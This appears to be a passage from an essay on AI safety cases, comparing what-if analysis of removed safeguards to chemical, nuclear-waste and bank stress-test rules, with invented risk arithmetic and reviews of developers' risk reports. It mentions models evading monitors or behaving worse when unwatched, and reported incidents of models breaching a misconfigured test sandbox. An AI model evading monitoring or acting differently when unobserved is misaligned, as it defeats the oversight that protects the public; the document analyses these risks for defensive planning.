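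Both measures are simplest for parts that either work or fail, such as pumps. Nybergh (2021), in *Identifying risky scenarios in nuclear waste management using Bayesian networks*, considers the usual versions ill suited to complex systems whose components have no clearly defined failed state. His thesis studies newer versions that apply to whole scenarios, including combinations of component states that make each other better or worse. An AI monitor is more like these components than like a pump. It may catch nearly every attack in English but few in Welsh, or slow down under heavy use, so the complete loss of the monitor is only one of several states worth calculating.

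### Failed controls in chemical plants

Since the 1990s, two US federal rules have required companies that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals to study what happens when safeguards fail. One is meant to protect workers, and the other is meant to protect people living nearby.

The rule for workers, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, lists "What-If" first among its accepted methods for analysing hazards, which also include checklists and fault trees. In a what-if analysis, a team works through a plant asking questions such as what would happen if the cooling pump stopped. The team does this to find possible failures and need not calculate a risk. But whichever method it uses, the team must examine the consequences if engineering controls or written procedures fail, and the range of possible effects on employees.

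The team must include at least one employee with experience of the process being analyzed and one member who knows the method of analysis. For the invented monitor, the experienced employee might be the person who reads its alerts. The employer must also set a written schedule for acting on the findings, document how it resolved them, and update the analysis at least every five years. For a new plant, it must resolve the recommendations before bringing in the chemicals. The rule's follow-up requirements make it harder to do a what-if analysis just for show.

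Guidance attached to the rule warns that temporary changes have caused catastrophes and that employers need ways to detect such changes. This warning could apply almost unchanged to AI developers. OpenAI's reduced safeguards during the July 2026 evaluation were one such temporary change.

The rule requires only a qualitative evaluation of the effects on employees, and a developer without defensible numbers can take a similar approach by removing one protection and checking whether the others still support the word "low". In Anthropic's 2025 table of sabotage pathways, for example, the case against the model copying itself out includes its lack of harmful goals, strong monitoring, limited stakes and the security of the model's files. If the developer removes the lack of harmful goals, the others remain. On the leaking pathway, removing it leaves only monitoring that Anthropic graded as weak.

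The rule protecting people nearby is more exact. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994) distinguish passive mitigations, such as an earth bank around a tank, from active ones, such as an alarm, which need human, mechanical or other energy input. A company whose process could harm the public must usually analyse two kinds of release, with different assumptions about which mitigations still work.

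| | Worst-case release | Alternative release |
|---|---|---|
| What escapes | The most that a single vessel or pipe holds | A more likely leak, such as one from a split hose |
| Weather | Light wind and very stable air, unless local records justify milder assumptions | Typical for the site |
| Passive mitigations | Count if they would survive the event | Count if they would survive the event |
| Active mitigations | Do not count | Count if they would survive the event |

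The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers the rule, discusses a wastewater plant with a chlorine scrubber, a device that removes escaping gas from the air. The plant's operator believes the scrubber would keep any release from reaching a dangerous concentration off the site. The EPA answers in *Active mitigation systems (e.g., scrubbers) and alternative release scenarios* that the operator cannot count the scrubber in the worst case but may count it in the alternative case. Even if the operator is right about the scrubber, the plant still has to calculate how far the chlorine would spread without it.

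Neither analysis requires the operator to estimate how often the release would happen. The main result is a distance, and the operator estimates how many people live within it. Leaving out frequency suits the worst case, which is meant to show what the active safeguards prevent. But an operator could make the alternative case meaningless by choosing a trivial leak, so the rule requires a scenario that reaches people or land off the site, unless none exists. The EPA also directs operators to consider the plant's accidents over the previous five years and the failures identified in their hazard analysis. AI developers could likewise require at least one what-if case that ends in harm and start from their own incidents.

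The chemical rule exempts an operator from preparing an alternative case if even the worst-case release would not reach a public place, the process has not harmed anyone off the site in five years, and the operator has coordinated its plans with the emergency services. The AI equivalent is an inability argument. If a model could not cause serious harm even without its filter, monitor and refusals, the developer does not need to study these safeguards one by one. The invented model fails this test unless the board would tolerate a risk of 0.03 a year.

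The operator must also record the assumptions behind each case, including how much each control or mitigation reduces the release. If a change on the site could reasonably alter the distance by a factor of two or more, in either direction, the operator must redo the analysis within six months. By that standard, learning that the hypothetical monitor missed 40% of attacks instead of 20% would require a new analysis.

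### Buried waste and the scenarios outside the sum

Nuclear-waste repositories are a closer parallel to a safety case with a numerical risk. A repository protects people through several barriers, such as a container, a layer of clay and the surrounding rock, and it has to work long after anyone can repair it. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Regulations and general advice concerning safety* (2009) require an analysis covering at least ten thousand years and sort the possible futures into three categories.

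The *main scenario* follows the probable development of the repository and its surroundings. *Less probable scenarios* include other sequences of events and damage caused by future human activity. The analyst chooses and studies *residual scenarios* regardless of their probability, partly to show how much each barrier contributes. (The name is unrelated to residual risk.) The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that the authority has since decided on new regulations for nuclear waste. The 2009 text may therefore no longer be current law, but it is still a clear example of the method.

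The authority advises that the main scenario should include realistic manufacturing defects. It is not enough to always assume that the waste containers stay leaktight over a long period, even if the operator can show that this is the most probable outcome. The same reasoning supports including the possible lack of a monitor in the invented base case. The Swedish approach can study some failures separately because its main scenario does not assume that everything goes well.

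The main scenario must also include any external event that the operator cannot show to be improbable. A similar burden of proof would be hard to meet for AI, since nobody can show that attackers are unlikely to find a new kind of method for getting past a monitor. A developer might include a cautious guess at that probability in the base case and keep the full failure as a what-if case. The guess may be poor, but leaving it out would treat the probability as zero. In the simple version of the example, a 10% chance that such a method defeats the monitor all year would raise the base case from 0.0002 to 0.00028.

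SKB, the company that manages Sweden's nuclear waste, used the three categories in its 2023 assessment of a repository beneath the Baltic Sea at Forsmark. It first identified what could affect the repository and described its expected state at closure. It then defined *safety functions*, the ways each part of the repository contributes to safety. For example, the clay around part of the waste should keep water from flowing through it, which can be measured by how easily the clay lets water pass. SKB examined these functions over 100,000 years in three possible future climates and used the results to choose its scenarios.

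In an earlier assessment, SKB also took each function in turn. It first asked how the repository might develop if it held more radioactivity than planned, if more water flowed through the rock, if the engineered barriers let water through or held radioactive substances less well, or if somebody dug a well. It then chose scenarios such as an earthquake, early freezing and defective barriers. An AI developer can work in the same order, first asking what would happen if attackers' requests reached the model unfiltered, and then which events could cause that. The developer is then less likely to overlook a failure because nobody could think of its cause.

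When a function performed poorly, SKB analysed it further and calculated the effect on people, because the repository could still be safe. It weighted the risks from the main and less probable scenarios by each scenario's probability, added them up, and compared the total with the regulator's limit. It excluded the residual scenarios from that total.

In the invented example, the earlier figure of about 0.00093 a year corresponds to SKB's total. It includes the possibility that there is no monitor and the possibility that the model is stolen. A case in which the filter disappears for no stated reason would be a residual scenario and would not be included in the figure.

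The purpose of the separate cases also affects which ones people choose. In draft guidance on near-surface waste disposal, the Scottish environmental regulator SEPA (2025) asks operators to consider appropriate "what-if" scenarios, for example to demonstrate that the system is robust. An operator trying to prove robustness will tend to pick failures that its design survives. The Swedish aim of showing what each barrier contributes makes such selection harder, because the analyst has to consider every barrier, including the one whose loss would be worst.

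Sweden also required a repository to have several barriers so that, as far as possible, a single deficiency in one would not make the repository unsafe. An operator could meet this requirement by showing that no single deficiency could lead to an unacceptable risk. In the invented AI system, the filter and the monitor both depend on the same small language model. Losing either the filter or the monitor leaves the other in place, but losing the shared model would raise the risk to 0.01. A developer has to test shared components as well as named mitigations, or the single-failure test will miss the most important single failure. Using two different language models would help, though perhaps less than the developer hopes, because models trained on similar data can misread the same wording.

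### What changes with an AI system

The method of removing each safeguard in turn works for AI without much trouble, but some of the assumptions behind the arithmetic do not hold. Removing a safeguard from the formula changes one number and leaves the others the same. This is reasonable for a repository, where engineers can calculate how much faster water flows through cracked concrete. But attackers look for weaknesses, so removing a safeguard from an AI system can also change the number of attempts. If word spread that the invented monitor was down, attempts might rise from 0.1 to 0.3 a year. The risk without the monitor would then be 0.003, which is 15 times the simple base case instead of five.

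On a pathway where the danger comes from the model's own actions, the model may also behave worse without the monitor if it can tell whether it is being watched. The misbehaviour rate that the engineers measured with the monitor running would then be too low for the what-if case. Touzet and colleagues note that developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, because that logic comes from training rather than design. They doubt that observing a model in the laboratory can give certainty about how it will behave elsewhere.

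This uncertainty weakens a check that other industries rely on. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. The worst-case chemical release is a check on probability estimates because a tank cannot release more chlorine than it holds. The invented developer's 0.03 has no such physical limit behind it. It is the risk with every listed mitigation gone, but it still depends on the assumed rate of attempts and the abilities that the engineers managed to find in the model. Touzet and colleagues want more research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe, partly to make firm guarantees possible.

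The distinction between passive and active mitigations is still useful, but AI developers have very few passive ones. Filters, monitors and people on call all depend on something else continuing to work. The closest equivalents to an earth bank may be a computer with no physical connection to any network, or a model that never learned a dangerous skill because the developer removed the material from its training data. Even these can fail if someone connects the computer to a network or trains the model further. A developer that strictly followed the chemical rule would have to give the filter and the monitor no credit in its worst case.

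The requirement that a mitigation must survive the event that starts the scenario carries over better to AI. If someone steals the model, the filter and the monitor no longer protect it, because they are separate software that the thief leaves behind. The stolen copy keeps its trained refusals, but only until the thief retrains it. Crediting the filter in a theft case would be like crediting a scrubber in a case where an explosion has destroyed it.

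The chemical rule bases its worst case on a single vessel, which makes sense if tanks seldom burst together. But thousands of customers may use copies of one AI model with exactly the same weaknesses, so a wording that defeats one copy's filter will probably defeat them all. If an attacker used that wording against 50 companies before the engineers noticed, the formula might still count one harmful event, even though the damage could be 50 times as great. For AI, the equivalent of the largest vessel is every copy that the same method could reach, so a what-if case should estimate that number. Copies are easier to fix than tanks, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can correct all of them in an afternoon.

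AI developers can switch off a monitor in a test environment, run the same attacks again and measure the difference, whereas waste engineers cannot remove the clay from a repository and observe the effect over ten thousand years. OpenAI's finding of a possible hundredfold difference between its July test conditions and the public ChatGPT product comes close to being a measured ratio for a group of protections, and it is larger than the ratio of 50 in the simple example. Such tests need especially strong containment, as the July attack showed.

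## Reporting the what-if cases apart from the base case

Once the developer has a base case and a table of what-if cases, someone has to decide which number goes on the first page of the safety case. Directors and journalists will repeat that number, often without the analysis that supports it.

In the invented example, suppose that work on the monitor is behind schedule, and the engineers have lowered their estimate of the chance that it will be working on the day of release from 80% to 70%. The filter is in place and tested. As in the simple version of the example, the filter and the monitor fail independently, and the monitor either works all year or isn't there.

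### Three headline figures

The developer could assume that its plan works, credit only the mitigations it has demonstrated, or weight the two possibilities by their probability.

| Headline (invented example) | Harmful events a year | Average time between events | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the plan works | 0.0002 | 5,000 years | The 30% chance of having no monitor |
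| Credit only the filter | 0.001 | 1,000 years | The 70% chance that the monitor helps |
| Weight by the chance of readiness | 0.00044 | About 2,300 years | Which of the two situations the developer will be in |

The law of total probability connects the three. To find the chance of an event, multiply its chance in each possible situation by the probability of that situation, and add up the results. The same rule works for an expected number of events. If *p* is the chance that the monitor is ready:

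*risk = p × risk with the monitor + (1 − p) × risk without it*

0.7 × 0.0002 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.00014 + 0.0003 = 0.00044

The other two headline figures come from the same formula, with *p* set to 1 or 0. A developer that assumes its plan will work is in effect setting *p* to 100%, even if it never states a probability. Each additional ten percentage points of readiness lowers the risk by 0.00008, so anyone who knows the two conditional figures can quickly calculate the headline figure for a different *p*.

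Crediting only demonstrated mitigations is cautious about the monitor, but it still assumes that the filter works. If neither the filter nor the monitor works, the risk is 0.01. A demonstrated mitigation can still fail, as OpenAI's sandbox did in July 2026. Once the model is released, the yearly risk will be either 0.0002 or 0.001. The weighted figure of 0.00044 is useful before release, to someone who has to decide without knowing which it will be.

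The choice of headline matters most when a planned mitigation would greatly reduce the risk. If the filter and the monitor share the weak language model from the earlier example, the three figures become 0.00069, 0.00145 and 0.00092, and assuming that the plan works understates the weighted risk by a quarter instead of more than half. The choice also matters more when there are more planned mitigations. If there are three, each independently 70% likely to be ready, the chance that all of them are ready is only 34%, so a headline that assumed all three would describe a situation that probably won't happen.

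The formula's accuracy depends on the two conditional figures. A team that finishes its monitor the night before release may have skipped some tuning. If the monitor therefore missed 40% of attacks instead of 20%, the risk with the monitor would be 0.0004 and the weighted risk 0.00058. The developer should base its estimate on the monitor it is likely to have at release, which may perform worse than the one in the design.

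### Would authors be more candid?

No author seems to have argued directly for or against keeping what-if cases apart from the base case in an AI safety case. The closest source is *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), which argues that companies should test their models both with and without safeguards and report both sets of results. The paper considers the objection that tests exist to support a safety case, so a developer with one convincing argument can stop testing. It replies that test results should also guide a company's strategy. If a model isn't yet dangerous, its refusal rate with safeguards on still helps the company judge whether those safeguards will be adequate for a more capable successor. If a model is safe with its safeguards on, results without them help people plan for the worst case.

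This proposal concerns test scores for existing safeguards, so it doesn't address the possibility that the monitor won't exist in time. But a developer can't calculate a what-if case without such scores. In the invented example, a developer that had tested only the finished product would have no basis for estimating what the risk would be without the model's refusals.

One argument for reporting what-if cases separately is that it makes authors more honest, because engineers can raise problems more easily. To include "an attacker finds a new way past the monitor" in the base case, an engineer has to give it a probability, defend that probability in a meeting, and be responsible for raising the headline figure, so it is easier not to mention it. In a what-if case, she only has to work out what would follow, and her colleagues can't accuse her of predicting it.

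The design of Anthropic's Risk Reports offers some support for this. Anthropic publishes them every three to six months, and they don't automatically block a release, whatever their conclusions. Holden Karnofsky, who defended the design, counts this as an advantage. As Zvi Mowshowitz relays the point in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a report that can't stop anything is more likely to be honest and complete. Mowshowitz had doubts about the reports at first, but after the second one he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed a good deal of alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. This is only one company, and Mowshowitz says his judgement assumes that Anthropic isn't leaving out the worst, but such disclosure is what one would expect if Karnofsky is right.

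If nothing depends on a document, its writers have little reason to hide things in it, but its readers also have little reason to act on it. Mowshowitz raises a related worry about Anthropic's current policy, under which the company is to make a strong argument for safety and judge for itself whether the argument is strong. He thinks a developer can always convince itself if the matter is important enough to it. What-if cases could make this easier, because a developer that has written ten pages about failure may feel that it has dealt with failure, even though the headline result hasn't changed.

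Touzet and colleagues describe a version of this problem that affects safety cases in general. Because whoever writes a safety case sets out to prove that a system is safe, a logically compelling argument can hide failures that nobody examined. They take the idea from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who called it "argumentative closure". They want developers to model risks thoroughly in their own right and then use the results as evidence in the safety case. This supports having people who aren't trying to reach a particular conclusion study failures separately, but it doesn't support leaving their results out of the safety case's conclusion.

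Candour is a reason to show a failure separately, but not a reason to exclude it from the headline figure. The engineers have estimated the probability that the monitor is missing, so the headline figure should include that case even if it also has its own page. If a developer reports 0.0002 and moves the missing monitor to an appendix, the only number most people will see leaves out a failure that the developer considers fairly likely and that accounts for 68% of the weighted risk.

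### Can the board trust the 70%?

The weighted headline also has a weakness, because the people who supply *p* are usually the people building the monitor. Psychologists have a good deal of evidence about people's forecasts about their own work. For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked psychology students when they would hand in their final-year theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could, but they took 55. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted.

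The worst-case answer matters here because it was a what-if case. The students had imagined things going wrong, and their estimates were still too optimistic on average. In later work the same psychologists asked students for dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing an academic project. The shares who finished by those dates were 13%, 19% and 45%. If the engineers' 70% were as unreliable as the students' 75%, the monitor's real chance of being ready would be about 19% and the weighted risk about 0.00085, nearly twice the headline figure. Engineers with a schedule and a manager may well estimate more accurately than students, but the board can't know how much more accurately unless somebody checks.

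Large organisations also miss their forecasts. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in almost nine projects out of ten, and were 28% higher on average. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years, although people normally learn from honest mistakes. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl concluded that promoters had deliberately understated costs to get projects approved. Motives are harder to establish than overruns, but an AI developer with a launch date has a similar reason to rate its monitor highly.

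Writing a what-if case in which the monitor arrives late may not correct an engineer's optimism about the base case. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) tested something close to this in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios While Predicting Task Completion Times*. Participants who wrote pessimistic scenarios for their own tasks mostly ignored them when making their predictions. They paid more attention to such scenarios when predicting how long somebody else would take. A developer therefore can't assume that good what-if cases will make its base case more realistic. Having someone outside the monitor team choose *p* may help more.

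Another remedy is to base the estimate on how similar projects turned out instead of the details of this one, which planners call *reference class forecasting*. If five of the developer's last ten safeguards were ready on the promised day, 50% is a reasonable starting point for the monitor, and the weighted risk becomes 0.0006. The engineers can then argue for a higher figure, but they have to explain why this project is different. A young company may not have ten past safeguards to count, but it could start recording each promised date and what happened.

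### What banks do with a bad year

Bank supervisors keep severe scenarios separate from forecasts but still act on them. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, describes a deep recession and calculates how much the country's large banks would lose in it. In the 2024 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by 36%. The Fed says the scenario is hypothetical and not a forecast, so bank managers can still plan for the ordinary year they expect.

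But the scenario has consequences in that ordinary year. Under rules the Fed adopted in 2020, a large bank must hold capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) equal to at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of at least 2.5%. The buffer is roughly the fall in this ratio that the Fed calculates for the severe scenario, plus a year of planned dividends. If a bank's ratio would fall by 3 percentage points in the recession and its planned dividends come to another 0.5, it must keep its ratio at 8% or more (4.5 + 3 + 0.5), and bigger banks need more. If the ratio drops below the required level, the rules restrict what the bank can pay to shareholders and senior staff.

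That 8% could be calculated without agreeing on how likely the recession was. An AI developer could similarly apply one test to the base case and another to the what-if cases. For example, the board might require the weighted risk to be below one limit and the risk without the monitor to be below a higher one. The what-if cases would then affect the decision even if directors didn't read the appendix.

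The comparison is weaker in other respects. The Fed chooses the scenario and runs its own models, while an AI developer usually chooses which failures to consider and calculates their effects itself. Banks also have a long record of loans that went bad in past recessions. Even with those advantages, a stress test can miss serious weaknesses if the scenario is too mild. In July 2010, European supervisors tested 91 banks and failed only seven. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later Ireland asked for an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The test probably did some harm by giving people who would otherwise have worried an official reason not to.

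### Which layout helps the board?

A board needs one figure to compare with its limit on risk, and that figure is easier to use if it doesn't include every conceivable misfortune. The board also needs to see what the figure depends on. From 0.00044 alone, a director can't tell whether to spend money on the filter, spend it on the monitor or wait. If she also has the figures with the monitor (0.0002) and without it (0.001), she can see that the monitor cuts the risk to a fifth and that finishing it is worth more than any small improvement to the filter.

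Bowman calls the work on Anthropic's first sabotage report a great source of roadmaps for future mitigations. Besides the neglected file permissions, it drew attention to a method for inspecting a model's internals that the company had not been prioritising and that could have made part of the argument much stronger. The team could not have identified these areas for improvement from a single overall probability.

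Separate figures also stay useful for longer. If the engineers report a month later that the chance of readiness has dropped to 40%, anyone with the two conditional figures can update the headline figure to 0.00068 without a new assessment. If the monitor breaks down after release, the developer already has an estimate for that case.

The usual objection to reporting what-if cases separately is that people don't read appendices. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has 186 pages. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), led with the overall rating and an unreleased model. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, agreed that both were real news but thought the most serious disclosure was in Section 4, which covers chemical and biological weapons. Although Anthropic had published this disclosure,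 a reader who stopped at the summary rating could have missed its significance.

People can also quote a conditional figure without its condition, making the risk look lower or higher than it is. A sales team might advertise 0.0002, and a critic might announce that the developer admits to a risk of 0.01, the figure with neither safeguard. Fear of such criticism is a common reason for leaving such cases out. Developers can reduce both dangers by never printing a conditional figure on its own, so that anyone who wants to mislead with it has to quote only part of a sentence. In the invented example, the first page could read: "About 0.00044 harmful events a year, made up of a 70% chance of 0.0002 with the monitor and a 30% chance of 0.001 without it."

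The 0.0002 figure is a fair headline only if the developer commits to not releasing the model until the monitor works. The 30% is then the chance of a late launch and adds nothing to the risk after release, but the 0.0002 depends on whether the developer keeps that commitment.

### What Anthropic's "low" includes

Anthropic states its ratings in words. Bowman says the company prefers the name "risk report" because "safety case" implies a rigour, based on decades of failure statistics, that AI safety doesn't yet have. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covered Claude Opus 4.6, and the company judged the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". METR (2026) agreed with that rating in its review of the separate sabotage report on the same model, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR said it would have been less confident if the model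 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

On 24 July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable generally available model, as posing very low alignment risk. It found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Three weeks later, the August report changed the rating to "low". The card for Claude Fable 5.1 repeats the change and attributes it to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures". Anthropic had therefore made the change well before Opus 5.5 came out.

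The word changed because of what Anthropic had learned about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the three breaches the company disclosed on 30 July came from a search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. The partner's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that protect the released products.

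The fourth incident dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It had already happened when Anthropic called that model's risk "very low" in February, and when METR took some comfort from the lack of major incidents. METR's statement was accurate because it referred to public use, but nobody had yet looked where the incident occurred. A what-if case for a misconfigured test would not have revealed the incident, but it might have prompted somebody to check the settings.

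Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on safeguards for its overall "low" rating. One of its eight main claims is that catastrophic harm from known misalignment, and from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, is "likely to be mitigated". Another is that harm from hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Both phrases allow for failure, so the overall rating resembles the weighted headline more than the one that assumes everything works.

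Undoing the weighting is much harder. The misalignment part has no separate section on the risk without monitoring. Anthropic discusses the main doubts in a section on limitations. One is that models may have stronger covert capabilities, meaning they are better at evading oversight unnoticed, than the company believes. The first main claim is that they probably don't, and much of the rest depends on it, just as the 2025 pilot report depended on the belief that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning. Anthropic could turn this limitation into a what-if case by assuming that the first claim is false and grading each pathway again, which wouldn't require numbers. Readers would learn far more from seeing, for example, that "low" would become "moderate" on two pathways and "high" on a third than from knowing only that the doubt exists.

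The disclosure in Section 4 shows why failures in existing safeguards need the same treatment as planned ones. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, reports that Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for the less novel kinds of chemical and biological weapons after learning of the gap, though no higher than "low".

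A rule that credited only demonstrated mitigations would not have caught this, because engineers had built and tested the classifiers but weren't running them everywhere. The mitigation record needs to include where each safeguard is running as well as whether it works. If Anthropic had already estimated the risk from contractors using an unfiltered model, it could have applied that estimate on the day it found the gap.

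Verbal ratings can also stay the same while the reasons for them weaken. According to the blog post, the rating for automated research, where the danger is AI speeding up its own development, remained "low" but with noticeably less conviction, partly because the models had become too capable for Anthropic's best tests. METR (2026) had already said in May that the February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A board that heard only the rating would not know that a warning may have been due.

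The outside reviews also have limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers had no independent way to check which safeguards were running. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz) sums up METR's position as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. Anyone who quotes the conclusion about risk should also quote the criticism of the methodology.

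### OpenAI and Google DeepMind grade something else

Anthropic's "low" and OpenAI's "High" measure different things, so comparing them does not show that OpenAI's models are far more dangerous. OpenAI's "High" describes what a model can do in a dangerous field, without counting its safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 framework made a similar distinction. In a passage that Collman and colleagues quote, the company said that its understanding of risk before mitigation should take into account a "worst known case" model tailored to the field.

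Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 also starts from capability. It sets "critical capability levels", each the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause a particular kind of severe harm. When DeepMind judges that a model has reached one, a company body must find the safety case adequate before general release. The framework therefore treats the model's danger separately from the quality of its protections, which is part of what a what-if case needs.

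The other half is an estimate of the risk once a protection is gone, which a capability grade can't provide. Two models with the same "High" grade may differ greatly in how much they depend on a monitor, because one refuses most dangerous requests by itself and the other doesn't. Collman and colleagues want companies' risk estimates to include a share for dangers nobody has identified. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, along with the thresholds that would make it stop. A capability grade and a verdict that the safeguards are sufficient give no figure for the risk with or without the safeguards.

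OpenAI has come close to publishing such a comparison once, when it reported a possible hundredfold difference between the July test conditions and the public ChatGPT product. Managers would have known how much protection they were giving up if they had seen a ratio like that before the tests, but OpenAI calculated it during the investigation afterwards.

DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro has a different gap. It argues from the model's inability rather than from mitigations, but it still assumes ordinary human oversight. The obvious what-if case is a team that accepts the model's code with little review. The pass mark on the stealth tests would then have to be lower, and a model that falls well short of the present mark might reach the new one.

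## Accepting the risk and setting the conditions for stopping

In the invented example, the board's risk estimates are 0.0002 harmful events a year with the monitor, 0.001 without it, and 0.00044 when the two are weighted together. To decide whether to go ahead, the board also needs a limit to compare these numbers with, and someone needs the authority to refuse.

The *risk owner* is the person or committee that accepts the residual risk and answers for it if harm follows. The owner needs the power to stop a release, because otherwise their acceptance is only a formality. The owner also shouldn't be the manager who promised the monitor, because that manager would be judging whether their own 70% was good enough. Even a well-chosen owner accepts the risk largely on behalf of strangers, since most victims of a break-in would never have used the model. In nuclear power, a regulator decides for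 such people, but AI developers mostly set their own limits and judge whether they have met them.

### As low as reasonably practicable

The simplest rule is a fixed limit on risk, but proposed limits for AI vary widely. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues used one in ten million a year for an event that kills 1,000 people, while Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1% over a set period as an example limit for a catastrophe. A fixed limit is easy to check, but it gives a developer just below it no reason to reduce the risk further.

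British safety law adds a duty to reduce risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, generally treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a company may continue only if any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. This test of *gross disproportion* comes from a 1949 court case about a miner who died when an unsupported section of roadway collapsed.

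Suppose that a harmful event in the invented example would do £1 billion of damage, and that the engineers could halve the monitor's miss rate for £250,000 a year. Halving it would cut the risk from 0.0002 to 0.0001, a benefit worth £100,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify the expense. Under the British test, the developer might still have to pay, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. The test has no fixed multiplier, but British practice has used figures from about two to ten, with higher figures for greater risks.

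Under ALARP, a manager also cannot drop the monitor just because the filter alone is good enough. If the board's limit were 0.002, the model would pass without a monitor, but the developer would still have to build one unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The rule works less well when the possible harm is extreme. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, roughly the figure British officials use, eight billion deaths would be a loss of £16 quadrillion. A measure that lowered the yearly chance of that loss by one in a billion would be worth £16 million a year. With a multiplier of ten, a company would have to spend up to £160 million a year on it. Almost any precaution would pass this test, including not building the model, and nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion change in risk.

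A second difficulty is that British inspectors rarely do this arithmetic. They usually check whether a company follows established good practice, such as the accepted way to guard a machine. AI developers have little established practice to follow, and it changes within months. For extreme harms, a developer would do better to set a maximum probability first, then use ALARP only to decide how much further to reduce the risk.

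### The break-even chance

Suppose that the invented board sets its limit at 0.0005 harmful events a year. It can now turn the what-if case into a decision rule by asking how likely a missing monitor would have to be before the weighted risk exceeded the limit. If *q* is the chance that monitoring is missing:

*(1 − q) × 0.0002 + q × 0.001 ≤ 0.0005*

*0.0002 + 0.0008q ≤ 0.0005*

*q ≤ 0.0003 ÷ 0.0008 = 0.375*

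The risk is acceptable if the chance of having no monitor is at most 37.5%. The engineers estimate it at 30%, so the plan narrowly passes. If the board instead used the developer's record, and only half of its past safeguards had been ready on time, the estimate would be 50% and the plan would fail.

The directors only need to know whether the chance is above or below 37.5%, so two people who put it at 10% and 25% can still agree on the decision. But this break-even figure depends on the rest of the assessment, as the table shows.

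| Version of the invented example | Risk with the monitor | Risk without it | Highest acceptable chance of no monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and monitor fail independently | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 37.5% |
| Monitor misses 40% of attacks instead of 20% | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 16.7% |
| Attempts are twice as frequent | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 6.3% |
| Filter and monitor share a weakness | 0.00069 | 0.00145 | None |

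In the last row, the risk is above the limit even when the monitor works, so finishing the monitor on time would not be enough. The board would have to refuse until the engineers had dealt with the shared weakness.

The board should also choose the limit before it sees the estimate. If directors settle on 0.0005 after hearing that the estimated risk is 0.00044, they have probably already decided to approve the project and chosen a limit that allows it.

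### From a percentage to a stopping rule

If there is a 30% chance of having no monitor, the weighted risk is acceptable, but the board would be accepting a 30% chance of running the model at a risk of 0.001, twice its limit. That might be reasonable for a decision the board has to make now, such as whether to book computing capacity for the launch. It makes little sense on the day of release, when the board can ask whether the monitor works.

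The better rule for release is therefore that nobody uses the model until the developer has shown that the monitoring works. This rule should cover employees and testers, since the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from an internal evaluation. It also needs a pass mark for the monitoring. With the filter working, the risk is 0.001 multiplied by the monitor's miss rate, so it reaches the limit of 0.0005 when the monitor misses half of all attacks. In the earlier invented test, the monitor missed ten of 50 attacks, so its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 34%. That result would pass, provided that the engineers ran the test in the setting where the model will be used.

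Once people are using the model, the board needs triggers for reopening the case. One is the monitor's miss rate. The developer might set this trigger at 40% in regular tests so that it has time to act before the rate reaches 50%. Another is the number of serious attempts. The assessment assumes one every ten years, which would mean only about a 0.5% chance of two or more in any given year. Two attempts in the first year would therefore be a strong sign that the assumed rate is too low.

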